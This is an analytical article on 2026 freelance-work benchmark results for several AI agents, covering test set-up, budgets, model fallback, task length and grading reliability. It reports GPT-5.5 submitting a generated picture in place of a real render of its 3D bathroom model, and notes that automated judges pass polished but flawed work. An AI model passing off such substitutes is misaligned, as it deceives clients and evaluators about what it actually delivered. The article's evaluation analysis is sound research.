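The Center added a computer-use tool that lets the agent take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot to see what happened. This matters for freelance work because an agent can write code that builds a 3D model without seeing the result.

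Each agent works on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, GIMP and Inkscape for graphics, Kdenlive for video, Audacity and MuseScore for sound and sheet music, and LibreOffice for documents. The agent has up to 24 hours per project, about twice the 11.5 hours a human professional spent on the median project, though some of that time may go to waiting for a video or an image to render. The agent can use an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-center chip, for heavy computing such as rendering.

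The Center also sets each model to a high level of reasoning effort, so that it reasons for longer before acting. It does all this to find out what a model could achieve on a real commission without being limited by a weak set-up.

### From first draft to final deliverable

The Center found one further addition especially useful. Agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examine it critically, so a second agent does this for them. The worker-critic loop runs as follows:

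1. The worker reads the brief and the input files and produces a first version of the deliverable.
2. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the deliverable in response to the critic's objections.
4. The critic reviews the new version, and the two continue until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out.

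Human evaluators then judge the final version. The critic's approval counts for nothing in the score.

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tried a simpler set-up with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model to take screenshots of its files and check its code for errors, but no second agent reviewed the result. They traced many of that year's failures to agents that could not check their own work and fix mistakes, particularly in architecture, game development and web development.

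A critic should help most with obvious faults, such as a file that does not open or a video that ends too early. It is less certain to help with an amateurish design, because it must first recognize the design as amateurish. The Center reports that the loop improves results and makes extra spending lead to better deliverables, but it has not published scores with and without the loop.

### What changed since 2025

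| | 2025 tests | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands or Scale AI's computer-use environment; Manus and ChatGPT agent used their own | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with computer use added |
| Time limit | 1 hour by default in the computer-use environment | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review by a second agent | No | Yes |
| AI media generators | Images, speech and video | None mentioned |

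OpenHands is an open-source scaffold in which the agent works by typing commands. In 2025 most models had either OpenHands or a graphical desktop, but the 2026 agents could combine a mature command-line program with computer use.

Several of these changes could raise the score of an unchanged model. A longer time limit lets slow renders finish, and better software gives the agent more ways to make and inspect its files. The critic can send back a draft that the worker would otherwise have submitted.

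A higher spending limit would have done little on its own. Scale Labs gives the 2025 limit as $30 per project, but the average deliverable cost only $2.34 to generate, and no run reached the limit. The agents stopped because they judged their work finished. A larger budget becomes useful only when the critic prompts them to continue, so the effects of the loop and the budget are hard to separate, even in principle.

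The possible removal of media generators is the only change that might have lowered scores. In 2025 the team supplied OpenAI's tools for images and speech and Google's Veo 3 for video. Generated images such as logos and advertisements were among the few successes that year. The Center doesn't mention generators in its description of the 2026 tools, but GPT-5.5 had some access to one, since it submitted a generated picture in place of a proper architectural render. If Fable 5 had none, it had to produce its images with code or the design programs.

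Earlier results on the index give only a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. GPT-5 completed two more projects through typed commands than with computer use, but its Elo scores in the two environments were 436.7 and 431.6, which means close to even odds in a direct comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 2.50% on Scale Labs' leaderboard at medium reasoning effort and 2.08% at the default setting, a difference of one project.

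Those effects are small, but the scores were also low. An agent that fails nearly every task may be too weak to benefit from better tools, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models of 2025 could not yet take full advantage of computer use. A stronger model might gain much more from the same improvements.

### Did Fable 5 win because it had more money?

Fable 5 could spend three times as much per project as Opus 4.8, but its tokens cost twice as much. Anthropic's *Pricing* shows the same ratio for every type of token. Even repeated input, which an agent re-reads at a discount on each step of a long task, costs $1 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $0.50 for Opus 4.8. If each model spent its whole budget on output, it could produce:

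- Fable 5: $150 ÷ $50 per million = 3 million tokens;
- Opus 4.8: $50 ÷ $25 per million = 2 million tokens.

Every token price for Fable 5 is twice that for Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's larger budget could buy 50% more tokens whatever the mix of input and output. The token counts are comparable because both models divide text in the same way, according to measurements in *Claude Fable 5* by the AI service provider synthorai. The two models could have bought the same number of tokens if Fable 5's budget had been $100 or Opus 4.8's had been $75.

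The Center explains that it chose the limits so that agents would not reach them on too many projects, and that Fable 5 needed a higher one because of its price. The price justifies doubling the budget, but tripling it would be justified only if Fable 5 also used more tokens than Opus 4.8. Other tests suggest that it doesn't always. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* reports that Fable 5 used an average of 924,000 tokens on APEX-Agents, a test of work in law, banking and consulting, while Opus 4.8 used 957,000. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, which is about 1.5 times the $1.80 that Opus 4.8 cost.

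Neither test has a critic that repeatedly returns work for revision, so spending on freelance projects could follow a different pattern. But if Fable 5 used about as many tokens on those projects as Opus 4.8 did, it had more budget left.

With a limit of $100 per project, Fable 5 would have lost only the successes that depended on spending more. The budget could account for its whole lead of 18 projects only if nearly half of its 38 successes were of that kind, or if Opus 4.8 often ran out of money shortly before it would have succeeded. Neither seems likely if agents seldom reached their limits, as the Center intended. The budget probably explains a few projects at most. The Center has not published a count of the runs that hit the limit, which would be better evidence, but it plans a more careful study of how spending affects the results.

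### Separating the model from the set-up

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code with the same desktop, time limit and worker-critic loop. The only published difference in their test conditions was the budget. The gap between Fable 5's 15.8% and Opus 4.8's 8.3% is therefore the best available evidence of how much the new model added.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is much less clean. That model scored 4.17% in Claude Cowork, a different Anthropic scaffold, before the Center introduced its new set-up. Dividing the rise into two steps gives a rough idea of how much the set-up could have contributed:

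- from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the total rose from 10 projects to 20, with a newer model and a new set-up;
- from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, it rose from 20 to 38, with a newer model and a larger budget.

If the new set-up produced all of the increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, it accounts for 10 of the 28 additional projects, or 36%. The true share is probably lower, because Opus 4.8 was two versions newer and presumably better at this work.

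This calculation assumes that the new set-up helped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 equally, which may not be true. A better model may make better use of a critic's objections, or use Blender well enough to benefit from having it. Some of the second increase would then have required both the new model and the new set-up. The totals are also small enough for luck to affect the comparison.

GPT-5.5 had the same desktop and the same kind of critic, but it worked in Codex CLI, so its 6.3% reflects OpenAI's scaffold as well as its model. The Center's approach is sensible for measuring what each company's products can do, since customers also tend to use a model in its maker's own software, but it is less suited to ranking the models.

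Separating the two factors would require testing the same models in both set-ups. The most useful test would be to run Opus 4.6 in the 2026 set-up, which would show directly how much the new conditions added. The next most useful would be to run Fable 5 without the critic. Neither result has been published, and each full run would require people to judge another 240 deliverables.

Other benchmarks separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, runs models in four scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. The task descriptions, files and 30-minute limit are the same in each, so differences between one model's scores can come only from the scaffold or from chance.

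The choice of scaffold can have a large effect. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares seven scaffolds and five models on a single software task. Two small open-source scaffolds were between five and 28 times cheaper than the five widely used ones, and they failed less often. The task required little more than typed commands and a few file operations, so the result may not apply to making a 3D animation. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a popular scaffold is always the best one for a model, and it leaves open whether Fable 5 could have scored higher with a different one.

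### When Fable 5 hands its work to Opus 4.8

Fallback adds another complication, because a test of Fable 5 partly measures Opus 4.8 whenever the older model answers a blocked request.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that several evaluators ran into this problem in June. Those who used Anthropic's programming interface had to choose between retrying refused requests with Opus 4.8 and counting the tasks as failures. Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators who read only the answers could miss it.

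How often this happened depended on the subject. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports fallback on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, the company's test of realistic office work.

Vals AI, another testing company, published Fable 5's scores both with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked requests and with those requests counted as failures. Counting them as failures barely changed Fable 5's score on the company's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the rank from second to 94th.

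*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is closer to the Remote Labor Index because it also uses long professional tasks, though it covers more science and checks results against verifiable outcomes. It reports refusals on about 35% of tasks, with Opus 4.8 often taking over partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the same tasks, so Fable 5 was clearly better when the classifiers did not intervene. On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, the pass rate was 17.6%.

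The Center for AI Safety has not said how often Fable 5 fell back during the test or how it treated those cases. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from later in 2026, says that Claude Code by default switches to an Opus model when a request is blocked and stays with that model afterwards. If a tester turns switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation, which would leave an unattended agent stuck. The Center probably kept the default, in which case Opus 4.8 may have finished some of the projects credited to Fable 5.

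A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *f* be the share of projects that Opus 4.8 took over and *p* the rate at which Fable 5 completes projects by itself. If Opus 4.8 succeeded on the projects it took over at its usual rate of 8.3%, then:

15.8% = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × 8.3%

Solving for *p* with the fallback rates from the other tests gives:

| Share of projects that fell back | Fable 5's own rate |
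|---|---|
| 2%, as on GDPval-AA | 16.0% |
| 8%, as on the Intelligence Index | 16.5% |
| 35%, as on Agents' Last Exam | 19.9% |

The true share is probably near the low end, because the index consists mainly of design, video, audio and architecture work, while the classifiers screen for topics such as hacking and biology. But they also check the files the model reads, and a run of many hours creates many chances for a false alarm. If fallback affected the score at all, it most likely lowered it slightly. A score that includes fallback is arguably more useful to customers, because they would get the same mixture of models.

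The classifiers also changed during the test. The Center almost certainly ran the last 22 projects after July 1, when Fable 5 returned with the stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the new version scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, the new version scored 43.3%, almost the same as the earlier 43.6%.

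Most projects in the Remote Labor Index involve making something new, so the stricter classifier should have affected them less than it affected debugging. Web games and data dashboards are the most likely exceptions. Fable 5's success rate on the last 22 projects was also close to its earlier rate.

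## Which freelance projects could Fable 5 do, and where did it fail?

Fable 5 completed 38 projects, but neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale Labs has published a list of them or a breakdown by field. The Center shows the model's work on an engagement ring, an animated advertisement and an apartment plan, but says a client would not accept any of the three as finished work. They show how much Fable 5 had improved on earlier models and are not examples of its successes. The Center also found that AI models did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer, although AI agents usually do worse on longer tasks in tests of software work.

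### An engagement ring with a new stone

A client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular with trimmed corners. The client wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and narrow with a point at each end. The brief required an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. The only input was an image with a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

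Changing the stone also means redesigning the metal setting around it, because a setting made for a rectangular stone does not fit a pointed one. The prongs, small claws that hold the stone in place, must also protect its two points, which chip easily.

The Center for AI Safety considered Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models, but still unprofessional on closer examination. It criticized the rounded prongs as low-effort. Design work often fails this way. The ring has the right stone and metal, so it might pass a checklist, but a jeweler would notice the poor workmanship.

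### A 60-second advertisement

The second client, Skyline Tree Services, wanted an animated advertisement of about a minute that would explain how the company cares for trees and make viewers trust it. It was to be flat 2D animation, with simple shapes and little shading. The client supplied only a recorded voiceover, so the agent had to work out what the narrator says and when, invent a scene for each part, and time the pictures to the words.

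In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 Pro video for what appears to be the same project as an example of failure. The Center for AI Safety says that by 2026, newer models in general produced smoother animation that matched the voiceover better. It does not say what was still wrong with Fable 5's version. Video is one of the largest categories in the index, so further progress on this kind of work could raise scores considerably.

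### An apartment and its bathroom

The third project was much larger. The client supplied a scanned cadastral plan (a property drawing from an official land register), photographs of the bathroom and additional measurements, 12 files in all. Mazeika and colleagues printed what is evidently the full brief for this project. It required:

- three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three photorealistic views and a sheet of materials, together with the 3D model files;
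- six furniture layouts for the apartment, with dimensions in feet and inches;
- four further plans for the best layout, covering the ceiling and lighting, the toilet, the electrical equipment and the floor finishes;
- a clean digital tracing of the original plan.

This adds up to at least 31 files, not counting pictures of the wall finishes. Many of the files depend on one another, so a misplaced wall in the tracing could spoil every furniture layout drawn on top of it. The agent also has to convert the measurements, because the cadastral plan is in meters.

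Fable 5 did best of the three AI models here, with more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. GPT-5.5 submitted a generated picture instead of a proper render. The Center for AI Safety again does not explain why Fable 5's work was unacceptable.

A floor plan's accuracy is hard to judge from a picture. In January, The Washington Post (2026) showed a plan by the best AI system in an earlier test that looked plausible but was completely wrong. That plan may have been for a different project, but it shows that a more professional-looking plan is not necessarily more usable.

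### What did Fable 5 do well?

The Center for AI Safety says that current models can finish some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. This suggests that some of Fable 5's 38 successes were in those fields, but the Center does not say how many, and it does not show any Fable 5 deliverable that evaluators accepted.

More is known about the successes of 2025, which Mazeika and colleagues describe by type of work:

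- **Audio:** agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voiceovers to intro and outro music.
- **Images:** they produced logos and advertisements. Manus, for example, made two Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe pictures and sale text.
- **Text and data:** they wrote reports, collected data from websites and wrote code for interactive charts.

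Mazeika and colleagues attribute this pattern to skills the models already had. Agents did well when the main difficulty was processing text or creating an image.

These examples come from very few projects. The six agents in the launch results had only 25 successes in total, and some of those were probably on the same projects. Fable 5 had 38, so it must have completed at least 13 projects that none of the six had. A breakdown by field would show whether those were more of the same kinds of work or successes in fields where every earlier agent had failed. The image successes of 2025 also relied on image generators, which Fable 5 may not have had.

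### How AI deliverables failed

Mazeika and colleagues also studied the 2025 failures. They grouped the evaluators' written comments from roughly 400 evaluations by type of problem and counted how many deliverables had each one.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes; robotic voiceovers; a working web game with amateurish graphics |
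| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one; missing source files |
| File faults | 17.6% | Corrupt or empty files; unusable formats |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes from one view to the next |

The shares add up to 113.7% because a deliverable could have several problems. They may understate how often problems occurred together, because evaluators stopped once they found a flaw that made the work unusable. An evaluator who found a corrupt file, for example, might never have commented on the quality of the rest.

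Scale Labs still lists these percentages on the page that shows Fable 5's score, but they describe the agents of 2025, and no one has published the same figures for Fable 5. The mix of problems has probably changed, because the worker-critic loop should have removed many of the more obvious faults. The ring fits this, since the Center criticized its quality. But it is only one project, and the Center probably chose its examples partly because they make good pictures.

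Another test, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), gives some idea of how agents failed in mid-2026, although it did not include Fable 5. It has 108 long computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim that requires evidence from emails, bank records and an old report. Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks, but its average score with partial credit was 54.8%. The model often did much of a task correctly and then missed something essential.

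The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could usually operate the programs and write the code they needed. They failed because they forgot instructions, guessed at missing information or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes. Similar lapses would hurt an agent's score on the Remote Labor Index, which gives no partial credit for a deliverable.

### Are longer projects harder?

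The apartment project suggests a reason to expect this. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of the 31 files right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of them right only 20% of the time. Longer projects usually have more parts, and so more opportunities for a fatal mistake.

A widely used measure of AI progress, the **time horizon**, assumes this kind of relationship. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025 using software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the best models' time horizon on those tasks had doubled about every seven months.

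Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR times skilled people on each task and runs each model on it about eight times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *β* is the steepness of the decline. If *β* is 1, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a horizon of two hours would then complete 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

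The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index. It grouped the projects by how long they took professionals and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. A flat line at 16% never reaches 50%, so it gives no time horizon. A rising line would eventually reach 50%, but the resulting horizon would be absurd because the model would succeed on longer projects and fail on shorter ones.

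The Center concludes that whether a model succeeds depends on too many things besides how long the work takes a person. A skilled person can sometimes transcribe music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but AI still can't do either. Playtesting is hard partly because agents see the screen only in separate screenshots, so the game has changed by the time they act. By contrast, an agent can write hundreds of lines of code much faster than a person.

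This is consistent with METR's results for software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons probably vary greatly between fields. It also describes the tasks as cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and results that can't be scored automatically.

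### Could chance hide a decline?

Differences in Fable 5's success rate between length groups could easily be due to chance, because it completed few projects. The professionals' times are available for 84% of the projects, or about 200, and at its average rate Fable 5 would have completed about 32 of them. If these projects were split by length into four equal groups, each would have about eight successes in 50 projects, with a 95% interval of 8% to 29%.

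A steep decline would still be visible. The table below shows what the time-horizon formula predicts if Fable 5's success rate was 15.8% on a project of median length (11.5 hours). The other two lengths are typical of the shorter and longer halves of the index. They are estimates from the mean and median times, which work because Mazeika and colleagues found that the times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve).

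| Steepness (*β*) | 4.6-hour project | 29-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 12% |

With about 100 projects in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points. If Fable 5 did equally well in both halves, a decline as steep as those in the first two rows is unlikely. The mild decline in the last row could easily be missed.

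The results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 add little evidence, since these models attempted the same projects and had even fewer successes. The self-reported times are also uncertain because professionals often rounded them, and random errors of this kind make a real trend look flatter. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that length matters much less across the whole index than a typical time-horizon curve would predict, but not that length doesn't matter at all.

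### Could the mix of fields hide a decline?

Longer projects might be harder within every field even though the overall success rate is flat across project lengths. This would happen if AI were better suited to the fields with longer projects. The numbers below are an invented example.

| | Short projects completed | Long projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Field that suits AI badly | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
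| Field that suits AI well | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both fields together | 16 of 100 (16%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

In each field, the success rate on long projects is half the rate on short ones. But the combined rate is slightly higher for long projects because most of them are in the easier field, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

The Center for AI Safety's own examples make this explanation plausible. AI is bad at transcribing music, which is short work, but good at coding, which is long work. The Center also accepts that time horizons are accurate within some fields, such as coding. In Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, the estimated horizon varies by many orders of magnitude between kinds of task. With differences that large, the kind of work could easily matter more than its length.

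The index has too few projects in each field to show reliably where Fable 5 succeeds and where it fails. Its 240 projects fall into 23 categories, or about ten per category. Music composition makes up roughly 6% of the index, about 14 projects, and Fable 5 would have completed only about two of them at its average rate. Combining the categories into a few broad groups, such as code, sound and visual design, would give a better test, but the Center has not published results grouped this way.

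Even a clear trend within one field would not prove that length itself causes failure, because the long projects could differ from the short ones in other ways. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a related point about METR's curves. They cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail, minute by minute, as it gets further into a task, although some researchers had concluded this from them. If the tasks differ enough in difficulty, the same curve could come from tasks on which the risk of failure falls over time, stays constant or rises.

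If the flat line is real, the longer projects in the index can't simply be more of the same work. Suppose that each hour of human work carries a fixed risk of a fatal mistake. The success rate is then *e*^(−*λt*), where *λ* measures the risk per hour and *t* is the project's length in hours. A success rate of 15.8% implies a *λ* of 0.16 for an 11.5-hour project but only 0.018 for a 100-hour project, so the longer project would have to be almost nine times safer per hour.

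According to Zhao, separating the effect of length from other differences requires testing the same task at several lengths. For the tree-care advertisement, researchers could commission 15-second, one-minute and four-minute versions in the same style. If Fable 5 succeeded on the short version and failed on the long one, length would be a much more likely cause of the failure than the type of work.

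### A test in which longer tasks were harder

*OSWorld 2.0* found the opposite of the Center's result. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that should take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer tasks. The groups are small here too, since the test has only 108 tasks, but several models' completion rates fell in the same way.

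Both tests included GPT-5.5, so the choice of models alone can't explain the difference. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed no task that should take a person more than 163 minutes. It completed 15 projects in the Remote Labor Index, where about 85% of projects took people longer than that, by the log-normal estimate. If its success rate was about the same at every length, about 13 of those 15 projects took people more than 163 minutes.

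The most likely explanation is that the extra hours consist of different work. *OSWorld 2.0* uses tasks that are long because they have many connected steps. The agent has to find facts in several programs, remember them and sometimes change its plan when a new message arrives. On the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets the brief and all the files at the start, and a professional spends many of the hours drawing, modeling or editing by hand. An agent can do some of that work quickly with code, even if it takes a person many hours.

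Limits on the agents may also have contributed. *OSWorld 2.0* stopped each run after 500 steps, and Opus 4.7 used 318 on average when it could take only one action per step, so agents may have run out of steps on some of the longest tasks. The Center set its spending limits so that agents would seldom reach them.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, human working time was an imperfect guide to difficulty, because many tasks that people found easy were still hard for the agents. A client therefore can't tell much about whether Fable 5 could do a project from the number of hours a freelancer would need. The type of work is probably a better guide, but the published results don't include Fable 5's success rate for any type.

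## Why do people still judge the work, and how reliable is the judging?

People still judge the work because the automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace them passed more than twice as many of the newer models' deliverables as human evaluators did. The human verdicts are more trustworthy, but the published evidence for their reliability dates from 2025, when nearly every deliverable failed and most verdicts were easy to reach.

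### The automated judge

Each evaluation by hand took an average of 11.4 minutes in 2025. At that rate, evaluating 240 deliverables three times each takes about 137 hours for a single model. Scale Labs lists this among the index's limitations because it makes it hard to test new agents often.

The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an AI agent that takes the place of the human evaluators. It opens and inspects the AI's deliverable and the reference deliverable in real applications, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. A single threshold for all projects controls how strict it is. The Center set this threshold using deliverables from four earlier agents: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. It adjusted the threshold until the judge passed about the same share as human evaluators had, which was 3.3%, or about 32 out of 960.

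The judge could have matched that total while passing the wrong deliverables, so the match did not show that it was accurate. A better test of its accuracy was on two newer models that were not used in the tuning. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the automated judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9 |
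| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3 |

Even if the judge passed everything that the human evaluators passed, it was wrong about at least 28 of GPT-5.5's 43 passes and at least 25 of Opus 4.8's 45, more than half for each model. The Center found similar overestimates across the range of reasonable thresholds.

The automated judge did better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, swapping two separate pairs of neighbors in a ranking of six models with no ties would give 0.89. The judge also placed both new models well above the older ones. But human evaluators passed a third more projects for Opus 4.8 than for GPT-5.5, while the judge passed only two more projects. The judge could therefore help show that a new model is much better than an old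 one, but not how much better.

The Center did not publish an automated score for Fable 5. Multiplying its human-judged score by one of the ratios in the table would not give a reliable estimate, because the overestimate changed from one group of models to the next.

### Why tuning on weak models failed

A judge could reject many of the earlier agents' failures without looking closely, such as empty files or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Newer models more often produce files that open, contain everything the client asked for and look good at first. The remaining faults may be a badly shaped prong on a ring or a wall in the wrong place, which a shallow check misses.

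The judge did become less accurate on the newer work. It passed only about 3% of all the earlier agents' deliverables, so it can't have wrongly passed much more than 3% of the unacceptable ones. At that rate, it would have wrongly passed about eight of GPT-5.5's 225 failures. Even if it also passed all 15 real successes, that would make 23 passes at most, but it gave 43.

The Center says people still judge the work because judging these projects requires the same skills as doing them. A judge has to open a file in the right professional program, use it competently and assess the work as a client would. Agents are still weak at using computers, so an AI judge has many of the same weaknesses as the models it judges.

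The worker-critic loop may have made the problem worse, though the Center does not suggest this. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had both revised their work to satisfy a critic, so many of their deliverables had probably passed one AI review before the automated judge saw them. The remaining faults would tend to be ones that AI reviewers overlook. Running the judge on deliverables made without a critic would test this explanation.

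### GPT-5.5's bathroom

In the apartment project, for example, a deliverable could look finished even if an essential part of it were unusable. The brief printed by Mazeika and colleagues requires pictures of each bathroom design as well as the 3D model in two file formats.

A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model it delivered was a malformed arrangement of plain shapes without surface textures, and could not have produced that picture. A client would discover this when they tried to change the tiles, view the room from another side or check whether the toilet fits.

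Someone who looks only at the picture sees a well-designed bathroom. To discover the substitution, they have to open the 3D file, turn the model around and compare it with the picture. Human evaluators can do this in the index's web viewer, which displays the common 3D formats. In training, they also learn about similar faults, such as files that do not match one another and generated images in projects that require vector graphics. The Center uses the bathroom to explain why automated judging fails, but it does not say how its automated judge rated this deliverable.

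METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a similar problem in software. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI models fix reported problems in open-source programs, and automated tests check the fixes. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept into a program, to review fixes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The tests run code instead of using an AI judge, but they too can pass work that an experienced person would reject.

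### OpenAI's automated grader

OpenAI found that its automated grader could not fully replace experts either. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on mostly office work from 44 occupations, with experts comparing each AI deliverable with a professional's. The team also trained a model to make these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

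Two graders picking winners at random would agree half the time. The experts beat that rate by 21 points and the automated grader by 16, so the five-point gap between them is nearly a quarter of the experts' margin over chance. The automated grader was least reliable on capable OpenAI models. It was built on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models often favor their own answers. The Center for AI Safety has not named the model behind its judge, so it is unclear whether the same bias contributed to the inflated score for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8.

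OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because its grader often could not handle them. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python code and struggled with sounds other than speech. Its difficulty with sound would be a serious handicap on the Remote Labor Index, where audio is one of the largest categories.

An agreement rate does not show whether a grader is biased. If a grader's mistakes go equally in both directions, they largely cancel out and the total score is still about right. The Center's judge made mostly one kind of mistake, passing work that people had rejected, so its totals were far too high.

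### What does 94.4% agreement mean?

The human evaluators' agreement rate of 94.4% sounds much better than the 71% for OpenAI's experts, but it was no better than chance at the pass rates of 2025. Chance agreement falls as the pass rate rises toward 50%. If two evaluators each pass a share *p* of deliverables at random, without looking at them, the chance that they agree is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The first term is the chance that both pass a deliverable, and the second is the chance that both fail it.

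| Share passed | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (Manus at launch) | 95.1% |
| 8.3% (Opus 4.8) | 84.7% |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | 73.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

Scale Labs still shows a 94.4% agreement rate on the page with Fable 5's score, but that figure comes from the original tests, and no one has published the rate for Fable 5. The same rate would be impressive for Fable 5, because it would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, meaning 79% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

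Mazeika and colleagues reached 94.4% agreement by revising the evaluators' instructions until agreement on a random subset of projects was at least 85%. That target was too easy, since evaluators who rejected all the work without looking at it would have agreed every time. The team expected agreement to fall as AI work improved. *GDPval* supports this, because its experts agreed most about the weakest models' work, which was easiest to tell from a professional's.

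The number of evaluators matters more when they disagree more often. If each evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Brand and Burnham point out that the number of evaluators in the later rounds is not public. Even for the launch, the paper's main text gives three evaluations per project, while an appendix gives two or three.

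### Which mistakes could the checks catch?

The team's audits are better evidence than the agreement rate, but they too suited the weak models of 2025. The team checked 50 random deliverables for undeserved failures and found none. At the pass rates of the time, only about one of the 50 would have deserved to pass, so the check showed that few failures were undeserved but gave almost no evidence of how often evaluators reject good work.

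Such mistakes could matter more for Fable 5. According to the audit, up to 5.8% of failures could have been undeserved. If that were true of Fable 5's 202 failures, it would have had about 12 more successes and a score of almost 21%. The real error rate could be lower, or it could be higher because more of Fable 5's work was presumably close to the standard.

In 2025, the team could recheck every success because there were so few. Rechecking only the successes can lower a score but never raise it, which makes the automation rate more conservative. The Center has not said whether it also rechecked Fable 5's successes.

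Short evaluations could instead raise the score. The 20-minute limit was enough for work with glaring faults, but Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer as the work improved. OpenAI's experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. In 20 minutes, an evaluator might miss a wrong measurement in one of the apartment project's 31 or more files. A polished deliverable could then mislead a person much as it does an automated judge, though probably less often.

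Epoch AI's page on the index is labeled "Not enough info". Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that the group reviews benchmarks and grades them as verified or flawed, or finds too little information for a verdict. Epoch gives no reason on the page, but the missing details about later evaluations would make it hard for any outsider to judge how reliable the newer scores are.

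### Do evaluators know which work is the AI's?

Evaluators know which work is the AI's, because the evaluation software shows the professional's work as the reference and the AI's as the alternative. Their training also teaches them to look for common AI faults. This helps them notice problems like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, but it could also make them judge the work more harshly than if a person had made it. No one has published a test of whether it does.

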